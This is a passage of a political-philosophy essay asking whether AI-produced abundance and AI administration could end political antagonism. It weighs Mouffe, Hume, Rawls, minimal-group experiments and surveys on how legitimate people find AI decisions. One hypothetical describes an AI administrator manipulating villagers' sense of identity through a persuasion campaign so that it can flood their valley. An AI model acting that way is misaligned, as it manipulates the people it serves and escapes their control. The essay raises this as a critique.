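A more modest argument is that an extra euro matters less to people who already have many, so they have less to gain by fighting over it. But when everyone is richer, there is also more to seize. If two camps each own half of everything, either can double its wealth by taking the other's half. Economists often assume that doubling your wealth always adds the same amount to your wellbeing, and if so, the seizure is worth as much to a rich camp as to a poor one. Wealth removes the motive only if people reach a point where they have enough.

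### Justice without scarcity

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined people whom nature gives everything their greediest appetites could want, without any work. He thought they would never invent justice, because nobody needs to call a thing "mine" if she can replace it just by reaching out. He pointed out that people already share air without owning it, and that where land is plentiful and water scarce, they may own the water and not the land.

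This is a good argument about property, but people also need protection from those who want to hurt them, and the abundance Hume imagines would not provide it. He seems to have seen this himself. In describing the poets' golden age, he treats its people's freedom from ambition and cruelty as a greater advantage than its rivers of wine and milk.

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, builds on Hume's account. He calls the conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary the *circumstances of justice*. One is moderate scarcity, in which people can produce more by working together but never as much as they all demand. Another is that people have different plans of life and different religious, philosophical and political beliefs. Rawls warns that the ideals of saints and heroes can be as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests.

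Tebble (2016), in *On the Circumstances of Justice*, follows Cohen in arguing that differences of doctrine would make justice necessary even without scarcity. Suppose one creed requires a certain temple, a second requires a different one and forbids the first, and a third forbids all temples. No amount of stone would satisfy all three. Tebble also quotes a later remark by Rawls, who accepted that people might overcome scarcity but assumed that deep doctrinal differences would remain.

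Someone who believes in abundance can reply that followers of the three creeds could live apart if land and buildings were cheap enough. This is a strong reply, and living apart would end many conflicts that now seem to be about values. The reply fails if followers of the third creed cannot tolerate a temple even in the next valley, or if parents and children in the same town disagree about which creed to follow.

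The difference becomes clearer if two groups share a quantity R of some good:

- If one group wants at least a and the other at least b, they stop competing once R is at least a + b.
- If each wants more than the other has, no value of R can satisfy both.
- If one wants a rule to apply to everybody and the other wants the opposite rule, R has no bearing on the dispute.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch studied competition for *positional goods* in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). These are goods that people can enjoy only if others have less or go without, such as a quiet beach or a top job. Hirsch argued that they become more important as a society grows richer, because people can already afford most of the other things they want.

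Suppose the town has 100 houses on a hill, where they are safe from floods and have a view of the river, and 1,000 families want one. If every family bids the same share of its income, the 100 richest get the houses. If everyone's income rises tenfold, the bids also rise tenfold and the same families get the houses. An AI administrator could hold a lottery instead, but it would have to defend the lottery to the families who could have bought a house. Rank is even harder to expand than the supply of hill houses, because the average rank among 1,000 people is 500.5 however rich they are.

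People can soften competition for rank by caring about different rankings. The town's best chess player and its best gardener may both feel successful, and abundance would give everyone more time for such pursuits. Different rankings help less with competition for political power, because two parties that want to change the same law in opposite directions cannot both succeed.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects exclusivity, status and human involvement to stay scarce after AI has made ordinary products cheap. In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others could not have it. The participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. In later work with Graelin Mandel, he found that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made art print, but only 21%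 to that of an AI-made one. These experiments suggest that some people want others to go without, a wish that greater production cannot satisfy. However, the experiments involved small purchases, and people who pay extra for a rare print may not want to fight anyone over it.

The economist Philip Trammell, commenting on the essay, doubts that people will keep spending on human involvement. Rich people have bought more of it than poor people since the Dark Ages, and we are now hundreds of times richer, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers. He attributes this to inventors, who kept giving us new things to buy. New inventions might distract people from rank as well. But Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) notes that in the standard economic models of full automation, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Nearly all income then goes to whoever owns the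 machines, so the distribution of ownership matters more than it does now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes an exception for positional goods in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what people would do if technology had solved their practical problems. He also points out that if the number of people, or of digital minds, grows as fast as production, the average share does not rise. Abundance would therefore depend on somebody deciding who may create new minds and how many, and people would have strong reasons to disagree about that decision.

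### Who would receive the abundance

Several recent writers expect politics to become more bitter on the way to abundance. The blogger frmsaul (2026), in *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, argues that voters in liberal democracies put up with inequality because they get economic growth in return. If superintelligent AI did all the work and allocated all the capital, inequality would no longer bring growth, and voters would turn against it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that AI companies' promises to share the wealth will not prevent a populist revolt, because a few people would become extremely rich while many others lost their jobs. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, accepts that AI could create superabundance, but explores the risk that it concentrates the economy so much that democratic institutions break.

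Workers would also lose a means of pressure. The economist Pascual Restrepo, quoted by Pethokoukis, writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with human-level AI "we would not be missed". Restrepo is concerned with the recognition people get from being useful, but the same change would make strikes pointless, and strikes have helped many poor people win political rights.

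People who live on a generous payment still depend on whoever can stop it. Optimists can argue that these are problems of transition which would end once everybody received enough, but that may be true only of the money. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* considers a future in which the companies that own the AI systems pay stipends to their users, and warns that belonging to a platform could then matter more than citizenship. A user with a generous stipend who wanted a say in how the company ran her town would still have a political grievance.

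### Laclau and Mouffe against the reconciled society

Marxists after Engels often expected a society without class divisions to have no deep conflicts. Laclau and Mouffe gave up this hope in *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy*. They traced antagonism to threatened identities rather than shortage, so they thought no economic system could end it permanently.

Laclau and Mouffe's example of a landowner expelling a peasant partly supports Engels, because if land were unlimited, the landowner would have no reason to expel anyone. They could reply that abundance might threaten the peasant in another way. If machines grow all the food, the landowner can let him stay, but nobody needs a peasant any more. He may be well fed and still feel that the people who built the machines have taken away his place in the world.

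This is a plausible reply, but it doesn't prove that he will regard them as enemies. Laclau and Mouffe can't rely on the constitutive outside either, because it need not be hostile. They need evidence about how people behave when they become richer.

### Evidence from rich countries

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart began to collect such evidence in the 1970s. He argued that people value most what was scarce while they were growing up, so those who grew up in security would care less about income and order, and more about self-expression and the environment. He called these values *post-materialist*. His survey asked people to choose two of four national goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Younger Western Europeans were more likely than their elders to choose free speech and a greater say in government.

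If Inglehart was right, prosperity changed what people disagreed about but did not end political conflict. Parties argued more about the environment, abortion and immigration. He and Pippa Norris later attributed much of the support for populist parties to a backlash among people who still held the older values.

Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out that rising prices were the only economic problem on the survey's list. When unemployment became the greater worry in the early 1980s, people who feared for their jobs could not say so, and many of them scored as post-materialists. Scott Flanagan objected that wanting order is an attitude to authority and need not have anything to do with money. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor found that education and the current state of the economy explained people's answers better than security in childhood. Cultural issues became more prominent in many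 rich democracies, but it is less certain that wealth was the reason.

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured hostility between parties more directly, by comparing how warmly people in twelve rich democracies rated their own party and its rivals over roughly four decades. In the United States, the gap grew from about 27 points on a 100-point scale in 1978 to about 56 in 2020. It grew more slowly in five of the other countries and shrank in six, including Germany, Norway and Sweden. All twelve became richer, so economic growth alone does not determine whether hostility rises or falls. Noam Gidron, James Adams and Will Horne compared twenty Western democracies and found more hostility where unemployment and inequality were high, which fits Engels's view, and also where political leaders clashed over immigration and national identity, which fits Mouffe's.

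The best evidence that abundance would end political conflict comes from research on violence. James Fearon and David Laitin studied civil wars between 1945 and 1999 and found them much more common in poor countries. They thought this was chiefly because poor states are too weak to police their territory, not because poor people have more grievances. If they are right, an AI administrator with excellent police might prevent civil war without reducing hostility.

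None of this tests what would happen under real abundance. People in rich countries still worry about rent, care for their parents and losing their jobs, and a country that doubles its wealth may still have just as many people who feel poor compared with their neighbours. Social media, immigration and party systems also changed while incomes rose.

### What abundance would do to different conflicts

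Abundance would remove the dispute over the reservoir. If robots cut construction costs by 99%, the reservoir costs €400,000 and the barriers €600,000, so the two plans tie if sparing each of the 200 households from displacement is valued at only €1,000. Hardly anybody thinks a family should lose its home to save the public €1,000. The town builds the barriers, and the villagers who refused to name a price keep their homes too. This is a real achievement, and people who admire political contest should not regret losing this one.

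The argument about closing the main street to cars would become easier. Free driverless buses could bring the villagers to the centre, and shopkeepers who no longer needed the income would have less to fear. People who like to drive to the shop door would still lose something if the street closed, but much less than before.

Abundance would leave other disputes much as they are. Suppose the town square has a statue of a general whom half the residents honour as their liberator and the other half remember for massacring their grandparents. Statues are already cheap, but the residents disagree about whom the town should honour. A second statue might only give them something else to argue about.

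Abundance could sharpen conflicts about who belongs. If every citizen receives an equal share of what the machines produce, each newcomer reduces everyone else's share, unless production is unlimited. Oil-rich Kuwait is a partial example. The state provides citizens with free health care and usually a government job, which makes citizenship very valuable. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government began stripping tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. Oil wealth is limited, and the emir may have had other motives, so Kuwait is weak evidence about unlimited plenty. But it suggests that a large common income can raise the stakes of membership. Digital minds would raise them further if each new one could claim a share.

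Abundance could also make the remaining disputes harder to settle. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished conflicts over "more or less", in which the parties can split the difference, from "either-or" conflicts, in which they can't. Politicians often settle either-or conflicts by offering material benefits, for instance by giving a region a new railway in return for its votes on a law about religious schools. A region that already has all the material goods it wants has no reason to accept the trade. An AI administrator that ended material want would therefore have less to offer its remaining opponents.

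### What would count as evidence

An optimist can explain away continued conflict by saying that there is not yet enough abundance, and Mouffe can explain away a decline in conflict by saying that antagonism remains possible. Engels wrote in 1877 that production could already give everyone a full and secure life. The world now produces roughly ten times as much per person, and politics has not disappeared. His defenders can answer that society never took over the means of production. Anyone who makes the same prediction about AI should specify in advance how much abundance is enough and who has to own the means of production.

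AI will probably make housing, care and transport cheap in some places before others, which would allow a fairer test of whether scarcity is the main cause of antagonism. If it is, hostility should fall in places that get these things first, compared with similar places still waiting for them. It should fall most among people who used to go without, and quarrels about religion or nationality should not grow to replace the old ones. Researchers would have to check that the benefits reached nearly everybody, because continued anger in a town where only the owners got richer would not count against Engels.

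Mouffe's view would gain support if people who said they had everything they needed still saw the other camp as a threat to their way of life. It would lose support if a generation grew up in abundance, kept free elections and real choices between parties, and never formed lasting hostile camps. The elections matter because people who cannot oppose their government may be quiet even when they are not content.

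## Whether welfare can stand in for group identification

A family with a dry house, a good pension and a decent school may still care deeply whether its side wins the next election. A *welfarist*, who judges a government only by how well people's lives go under it, can treat this concern as a pastime, or as a sign that the family does not yet trust the government to look after it. Mouffe thinks people act politically because they belong to a "we" and want it to prevail. If she is right, an AI administrator could make everyone healthier and richer without giving them something they want from politics.

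### What Mouffe means by passions

Mouffe has often written about passions in politics, including in the essay *Politics and Passions* (2002). In *The affects of democracy*, she distinguishes passions from emotions, which usually belong to individuals. Passions are common affects that people mobilise when they form a political "we" against a "they". A driver's anger at a cyclist who scratched his car is an emotion, but it becomes a passion when he shares it with other drivers and it helps to unite them as a camp. Mouffe chose the word "passions" partly because she wanted its violent connotations to suggest conflict.

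She takes the mechanism from Sigmund Freud, who held that Eros, the energy behind love, also binds groups together. Mouffe considers this energy malleable. No class or nation has feelings that belong to it by nature, so different kinds of politics can attach the same people to different groups. She adds Spinoza's idea that people act when something outside them arouses a desire in them. Meetings, marches and shared work can do this, but an argument alone usually can't. Mihai, in *Theorizing Agonistic Emotions*, describes the person in Mouffe's theory as perpetually looking for an identity that never quite fits, and no amount of public services would end that search.

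Mouffe complains that one school of democratic theory explains politics by interests and another by reasons and moral concerns. Her case against interests is stronger. A woman who rents a house in the valley and works in the town has interests as a tenant, as a villager and as a commuter, and the reservoir affects each of them differently. She can't calculate what is good for "people like us" until she has some idea of who "us" is. Against reasons, Mouffe argues that people can accept an argument for equality without being moved to act on it. She likens loyalty to democracy to what Wittgenstein called "a passionate commitment to a system of reference". But reasons can help to form an identification, even if they can't replace it. The woman may come to see herself as a tenant because a neighbour shows her that every landlord in the valley has raised the rent.

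Parties give passions a democratic form by offering people a name, a history, a programme and an opponent. In *On the Political*, Mouffe draws on the writer Elias Canetti, who compared a parliament to two armies that have agreed not to kill. The parties measure their strength by counting votes, and the losers accept the count without believing that it proved them wrong.

In her later work, Mouffe advises the left on which passions to use. According to *Popular passions and the left* (Phipps, 2023), a review of her book *Towards a Green Democratic Revolution*, she thinks the Covid pandemic left people wanting protection, and that the left will lose them to the right if it dismisses this wish as conservative. A welfarist could reply that people who want protection want welfare. Mouffe would agree that they want to be safe, but they also form a view about who protects them and from whom, and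 parties compete to supply that view.

### The minimal-group experiments

The best-known experimental evidence that people care about a "we" for its own sake comes from a study of schoolboys in Bristol. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) tested whether people would favour their own group when they had nothing to gain by it and no history of hostility. The boys, aged 14 and 15, guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then told each boy privately that his answers placed him in a particular group, such as the boys who preferred Klee, but they had assigned the groups at random.

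The boys did not know who else was in their group. Each filled in a booklet, awarding small sums to pairs of other boys whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could never award anything to himself. Each page had a matrix of paired amounts, and he had to choose one pair. These are five of the thirteen pairs from one matrix:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
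| Member of other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

A welfare maximizer chooses E however much weight it gives each boy, because both recipients get more under E than under any other pair. A boy who cared only about his own group's income would also choose E. The only reason to choose A is to put the other group behind, which leaves one's own group with 12 fewer points than E would.

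The boys' choices fell well short of E, and fairness also pulled them towards C. But Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that when subjects favoured their own group, the size of its lead mattered more to them than its profit. They explain this by *social identity*, the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups she belongs to. People want to think well of themselves, so they want their group to compare well with others, and in the booklets money was the only thing to compare.

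The basic effect has held up. Billig and Tajfel found it again in 1973 after telling subjects that the groups were random. Lemyre cites more than 20 early experiments with variants of the procedure. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas warn in *Minimal Group Effect* that most of the research used white, middle-class students from the Global North. But in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025), Rahal and Spuntrup found favouritism in every country they studied, though its strength varied.

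Psychologists disagree much more about what causes it. Gerard and Hoyt suggested that subjects discriminate because they think the experimenters expect them to. Tajfel replied that this doesn't explain why a mere hint about groups suggests competition, when it could just as well suggest sharing, or cooperating to get as much money as possible from the experimenters. Very few subjects guessed the hypothesis, and those who did, didn't always act on it.

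Kaufman's *In-Group Favoritism Is Difficult to Change* describes another explanation, which is that people favour members of their group because they expect the same in return. This explains generosity within the group, but not why anyone would move away from E, since boys who were trading favours would all do best by giving one another 19.

The most serious recent challenge is that groups may not be necessary. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, ran seven preregistered experiments with over 1,400 people. Without any mention of groups, participants learned only whether a recipient had made the same choice or got the same coin-toss result as they had. Gaskell, in *Random Similarities Can Invoke Discrimination*, reports that participants gave on average 43.1% more to people who matched them. If a matching coin toss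 is enough, the Bristol boys may have been reacting to individuals who were like or unlike them, without identifying with a group. Tajfel's defenders can answer that people who both tossed heads may think of themselves as a group without being told to. They can also point to Billig and Tajfel, who found that random groups produced more discrimination than similarity did.

Two other findings limit what Mouffe could take from this research. According to *Desire to be in a group leads to harsher judgment of others* (2020), Rachel Kranton and colleagues found that some people, whom they called "groupy", treated recipients differently by group whether the groups were based on politics or on something trivial, while others did so in neither case. Members of political parties showed more bias than independents who held the same opinions. So people do want a side, but to very different degrees. *The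 minimal group paradigm*, a preliminary study that sorted people into three groups instead of two, found no discrimination.

Dividing small sums in a booklet is also very different from civil conflict. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan to test, in more than 50 nations, whether bias towards a meaningless group even correlates with bias towards one's own nation or family. The experiments show that many people will give up some money for a lead over others, but not that having or lacking a lead makes people enemies.

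### How legitimate people find decisions by AI

Researchers have also asked people directly what they think of government by AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, includes an early experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020). They had 572 people on a German volunteer panel read about how the European Union sets its budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a third politicians passed the budget the AI had suggested.

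On a five-point scale, people rated the AI acting alone 0.49 lower than the politicians on whether citizens could influence the decision, and 0.35 lower on whether the process was fair and appropriate. They were also less willing to accept the AI's decision and less confident that it would achieve the budget's goals. The mixed arrangement scored 0.26 lower than the politicians on influence and about the same on everything else. The politicians themselves scored only 1.9 out of 5 on influence.

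Because these readers doubted the AI's results as well as its procedure, the experiment can't show whether they would have given up influence for better results. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, come closer to testing that. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. When the description said that AI did the routine work and brought real benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but the feeling of having lost control over government also rose, by 0.36 on a seven-point scale. That combination is hard to explain if people care only about the quality of the service.

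The feeling of lost control rose much further, from 4.14 to about 5.4, when the description added that the state could no longer manage without the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Trust then fell below the level for human officials. This comparison is less fair, because the researchers listed no faults in the human officials. A description of a human office that ignores every appeal might have alarmed people just as much.

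People seem more relaxed about AI that only assists. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Respondents rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale when AI supported the human decision-makers than when no AI was involved, but scores for fairness, results and acceptance did not differ. The small gap in influence may have little to do with AI, because only the version without AI included a citizens' council. Telling people that the energy supply was a matter of national security made no detectable difference.

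*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay 2026) describes another experiment, in which all 181 participants saw decisions go against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and a display showed those experiences beside predicted support for the policy. Participants who had explored the display found the decision more legitimate and understood the other side better. The display worked by showing people their opponents' reasons and lives, which is closer to recognition between adversaries than to better services. A welfarist can still welcome the result, since an AI administrator could offer such a display with every decision.

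Voters have had few chances to act on such opinions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60% of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. It also describes a candidate who offered to let an AI run Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people. Support fell over successive elections, and in 2022 the "AI mayor" received only 516 votes. Fringe candidates lose for many reasons, so this shows little more than that early curiosity did not turn into lasting support.

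Most of these experiments measured whether people felt they had influence or control, not whether they identified with a group. A person may want a say simply as an individual who dislikes being ordered about. The results therefore suggest that people want more from government than good outcomes, but they don't establish that people also want to be part of a "we".

### Belonging as one more good

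The welfarist can accept all these findings. If people need to belong, then belonging is part of their welfare, and the administrator should add it to any objective that omits it. In the flood dispute, with each displaced household valued at €80,000, adding €5 million for the end of the village as a community was enough to save the valley. The administrator could also pay for choirs, festivals and village halls, and hold elections if people enjoy them.

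This is a good reply for much of what people mean by belonging, since a choir does not need another choir to suffer. It works less well for the kind of belonging that the Bristol boys gave up points for. Suppose each group gains b for every point by which it leads the other and loses b for every point by which it trails. Under A, one group gains 6b and the other loses 6b, so the amounts cancel and the total is still 8. An impartial maximizer therefore still chooses E when it counts both groups' wish to be ahead. The same problem arises when two parties each want to govern.

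The administrator could avoid this by changing what the groups compare. Tajfel and Turner say that people compare their group only with others they consider relevant, and only on qualities they value. If the villagers took pride in their gardens and the townspeople in their school, both could feel ahead. But the administrator would then be deciding what the villagers should be proud of, which goes beyond meeting a need.

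It would also have an incentive to go further. Suppose a €1 million campaign could persuade the villagers to think of themselves as townspeople who live upstream. The €5 million loss disappears, and the reservoir's total cost is €57 million including the campaign, against €60 million for the barriers, so the administrator runs the campaign and floods the valley. It would do this even though no one had lied to it or given it a bad objective, because changing the villagers' identity costs less than respecting it. The experiments suggest that such changes can be easy to make, at least for shallow identities. Pechar and Kranton (2016), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination*, found the strongest evidence of an effect on group bias for two things a government could readily influence: how salient people's group membership is to them and which norms they have in mind.

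Human governments also reshape people's identities. French schools once punished children for speaking Breton, in order to make them French. Mouffe would struggle to object to shaping identities as such, since she thinks all collective identities are constructed and wants parties to construct them. Her objection has to be that a single administrator does this without the competition that parties face. When parties compete, a villager who is told that she is really a townsperson can also hear from a party that says she is being robbed. Under a single administrator she hears only one account, and the administrator then measures its success by the satisfaction of the people it has changed.

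A defender could forbid the administrator to influence identities. This rules out the €1 million campaign but is hard to apply in general, because every school syllabus and housing plan affects whom people mix with and how they see themselves. The administrator could instead judge policies by the identities people have now. That would protect the villagers, but it would also preserve attachments that people might be glad to outgrow, including those of groups that have learned to think little of themselves. Tajfel and Turner observe that when a low-status group cannot imagine any alternative to its position, there is less hostility but the group's self-esteem suffers. An administrator that counted hostility and overlooked self-esteem would have a reason to keep the group from imagining an alternative.

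Political belonging is also difficult to supply deliberately. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some goods, including the satisfactions of political participation, come only as by-products of aiming at something else. Party members feel solidarity because they are trying together to save the valley. If they learned that the administrator held elections to foster their solidarity and would decide about the valley by itself, they would have little reason to feel it.

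Football is the obvious counterexample. Supporters identify intensely with a side that they know governs nothing. So an administrator might satisfy many people's wish for a "we" with sport, and this could be enough for those who never cared much about politics. It would not help a villager whose side has something at stake, such as her house, because winning a match would not save it. Sport also doesn't always stay separate from politics. In Constantinople in 532, the rival supporters of two chariot-racing teams, the Blues and the Greens, united against the emperor Justinian and burned down much of the city centre.

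### Whether mobilizing passions feeds hatred

An AI administrator would not need to stir up a crowd, and many people would see that as a reason to prefer it to Mouffe's parties. Her own sources support their worry about crowds. In *On the Political* she cites Freud's remark that it is always possible to bind many people together in love if others are left over to receive their aggression. Mihai also describes the "they" in Mouffe's theory as the target of an aggressive force. A hostile review of *Towards a Green Democratic Revolution* in Sublation Magazine objects that her strategy means playing on people's fears.

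Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that, in experiments, discrimination increases when people believe they chose their group or share a common fate with it, and when researchers prime them with loyalty, competition or the immorality of the other group. A successful party creates most of these conditions among its members. Mouffe tells parties to treat opponents as adversaries and not as evil, but it may be difficult to create the other conditions without also leading members to see opponents as immoral.

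Mouffe has two good answers. One is that the passions exist whether or not democrats appeal to them, so a party that relies only on policy papers leaves them to its rivals. She follows Spinoza, who held that only a stronger, opposite affect can displace an affect. The other is that norms matter, since Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues also report that emphasising egalitarian values reduces discrimination, and Mouffe requires adversaries to share a commitment to equality. Their research therefore gives some support to her conflictual consensus as well as to her critics.

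It gives less support to the *left populism* Mouffe recommends, which draws a single frontier between the people and those in power. The adversary is supposed to be the forces that promote neoliberalism, but it is hard to stay angry with something so abstract, and campaigns against financiers have repeatedly turned into campaigns against Jews. If two camps lead to more bias than three, she would do better to defend a parliament of several parties whose supporters sometimes need one another.

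The administrator also gains less than it seems from not having to stir people up to stay in office, because it can't stop others from doing so without silencing them. Those people would offer a side to take, while the administrator would have only results to offer. It would have no local members to knock on doors and argue with their neighbours, as La France Insoumise activists did in towns that had been voting for the Front National.

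## Whether excluded conflict becomes more hostile

Mouffe's displacement claim implies that politicians should find it easier to stir up anger against an AI administrator if its opponents have no legitimate way to win. The claim is the last premise of the objection to AI government and the one that evidence could most easily overturn.

### What would refute the claim

Losing makes people angry under any political system. To test whether conflict turns more hostile without a legitimate outlet, researchers therefore need to separate the effect of having no way to win from the effect of losing.

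Suppose the governments of two similar towns each decide to flood a valley. In one town, voters can elect a council that reverses the decision. In the other, the government is an AI whose objective nobody can change. Every year, researchers ask the flooding's opponents in both towns whether its supporters should still have the right to vote and hold office. The share who say no rises from 10% to 18% in the town with elections and from 10% to 25% in the town with the AI. The comparison suggests that losing accounts for 8 percentage points of the increase in the AI's town, and having no way to win accounts for the other 7. A critic who looked only at that town would blame the AI for all 15.

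One pair of towns could differ for many reasons, so researchers would need a lot of pairs. If the gap in hostility stayed close to zero over several elections, or if the towns with elections became more hostile, the claim would be false for conflicts of this kind. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as hostility. A march against the reservoir should not count, since adversaries march too. Mouffe also allows that exclusion can lead to apathy, so her defenders would have to say in advance who will become hostile and who will give up.

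### Measuring the denial of legitimacy

Anger at opponents is easier to observe than denial of their right to take part. Most large studies of political hostility online measure only how negative people are. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, try to distinguish the two. They count a tweet as *antagonization* if its author portrays somebody as an enemy or a threat, or attacks them with insults, ridicule or dehumanizing metaphors. They count it as *criticism* if its author objects to what somebody does or proposes without doing any of these things. "The council has underestimated the cost of the barriers" would be criticism, and "the townspeople are parasites" would be antagonization.

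The study covers more than 17 million German-language tweets on trending topics, from April 2021 to July 2023. Pournaki and Olbrich each labelled the same 1,000 tweets by hand. They disagreed about 256 of them, often over where criticism ends and ridicule begins, and settled the disagreements by discussion. A language model then labelled the whole collection, and the researchers used the hand-labelled tweets to correct the totals for the model's errors.

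An estimated 32.7% of the tweets contained antagonization and 21.1% contained criticism. Trending topics attract quarrels, so the study also included a random sample of German tweets from four of the same months, in which antagonization averaged 18.2% and criticism 12.0%. In the main collection, 48.8% of tweets from right-leaning accounts were antagonizing, compared with 28.4% of those from left-leaning accounts.

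Pournaki and Olbrich say they are not measuring antagonism exactly as Mouffe understands it. They study only what people write, and antagonism in her sense can exist without anyone tweeting about it. Their "criticism" is also narrower than her agonism, because adversaries may be passionate and even rude. Someone who calls the mayor a clown but would never stop her from standing again is an adversary by Mouffe's test, yet his tweet would probably count as antagonization. A polite proposal to take away the villagers' vote might count as criticism. To test the displacement claim, researchers should therefore ask people directly which rights they would leave their opponents.

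Pournaki and Olbrich suggest that the difference between left and right is partly explained by the right being in opposition for most of the period, since earlier research found that parties are less civil in opposition. This doesn't support Mouffe, because being in opposition isn't exclusion in her sense. The Christian Democrats could expect to win again, and in 2025 they did.

The far-right AfD is a closer case, since the other parties refuse to govern with it. It was the sixth most common target in right-leaning tweets, partly because its sympathisers complained about how others treated it. One wrote sarcastically that the domestic intelligence agency "ensures the right election results". Some people on the right evidently connect their hostility with being excluded, but the tweets can't show whether exclusion made them hostile or whether other parties excluded the AfD because its politicians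 and supporters were hostile.

The study also suggests a cause of hostility unrelated to exclusion. The most active retweeters shared antagonizing tweets from their own camp about twice as often as neutral ones. When the tweets came from the other camp, critical ones were also shared more often than neutral ones, but antagonizing ones were shared little or no more often. Few people retweeted their opponents at all. Pournaki and Olbrich infer that antagonizing opponents serves more to hold a camp together than to persuade outsiders. If so, even a party with a good chance of winning has a reason to antagonize its opponents.

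### Ethnic groups without a share of power

The best evidence for the displacement claim comes from civil wars. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used data on every politically relevant ethnic group's access to central state power from 1946 to 2005. They found that conflict with the government was more likely when a group's representatives had no share of power, especially if they had lost their share recently. It was also more likely when the group could mobilise many people or had fought before.

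Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) found that highly diverse societies were no more prone to armed conflict than others. Rebels were more likely to challenge states that excluded large parts of the population because of their ethnic background. This fits Mouffe's view that differences between groups are usually harmless and become dangerous under particular political conditions. But Wimmer and colleagues also found that violent infighting became more likely when many competing elites shared control of a divided state, a danger of power-sharing that Mouffe's claim leaves out.

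Exclusion also seems to matter more when there is something valuable to fight over. *Political Exclusion, Oil, and Ethnic Armed Conflict* (Asal, Findley et al., 2016) found that armed conflict was more likely for excluded groups with oil in their territory than for those without it.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that exclusion is harmless, but governments don't exclude groups at random. They may shut out the groups they already expect to rebel, in which case some of the hostility came before the exclusion. The finding about groups that had recently lost power has the same weakness, because a government may purge a group's leaders when it suspects them of planning a coup.

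It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to an AI administrator. Cederman and colleagues, quoted on the political science site Good Authority, describe the state as "captured to different degrees by representatives of particular ethnic communities". People without power in such a state can see who has taken it. If an AI administrator excluded everybody equally, no community could say that another had captured the state, an advantage that advocates of AI government should emphasize more. But the advantage would last only as long as people believed the exclusion was equal. If the engineers all came from the capital, or the system had learned from the decisions of officials who belonged to one group, others could blame a particular group for their exclusion.

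### Party systems that closed and party systems that stayed open

Mouffe developed the claim to explain Western European elections, and there is evidence for its first step. Jae-Jae Spoon and Heike Klüver (2019) studied how European voters moved between parties from one election to the next. They found that voters were more likely to leave the mainstream parties of left and right when those parties had moved closer together, as Mouffe would expect of people who want a real alternative. But the study does not show that these voters became more hostile. Switching to the Greens does not make a voter anyone's enemy, and even a voter who switches to the far right is still using a legitimate outlet.

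The United States is a harder case for Mouffe. Its two main parties offer clearly different programmes and regularly replace each other in office, yet the hostility that Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured there rose while the parties were moving apart. On 6 January 2021, supporters of a president who had lost an election stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying the result. Mouffe could reply that both parties long accepted much the same economic policy, so people fought over morals and identity instead. That may be true of the 1990s, but any two parties agree about something, so the same reply could be used to deny that any party system offered a real choice. The American case shows that a real choice does not prevent enmity, though Americans might have become even more hostile without one.

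### Whether losers care how they lost

The claim also assumes that people on the losing side care about more than the result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) doubt that procedures make much difference. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* reports 28 experiments, most of which used written scenarios. In one, people imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. They said which decision they would prefer, then learned what the decision was and whether experts, local politicians or a referendum had made it. Across the experiments, people's willingness to accept a decision depended overwhelmingly on whether it was the one they wanted.

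Esaiasson and colleagues explain this by separating two steps that other researchers tend to run together. A better procedure has to make people think the decision was fairer, and thinking so has to make them more willing to accept it. The total effect is the product of the two. Suppose that, on scales from 0 to 100, a referendum raises perceived fairness by 10 points compared with a decision by experts, and that each point of fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 points. The referendum then gains only

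10 × 0.4 = 4 points of acceptance

Losing lowers people's acceptance of a decision directly, and also indirectly by making them think worse of the procedure. As an invented example, losing might lower acceptance by 30 points directly and perceived fairness by 20 points. If that fall in perceived fairness lowers acceptance by another 8 points, the total drop is 38. The example shows how people can sincerely value fair procedures and still be hardly more willing to accept a decision because of them.

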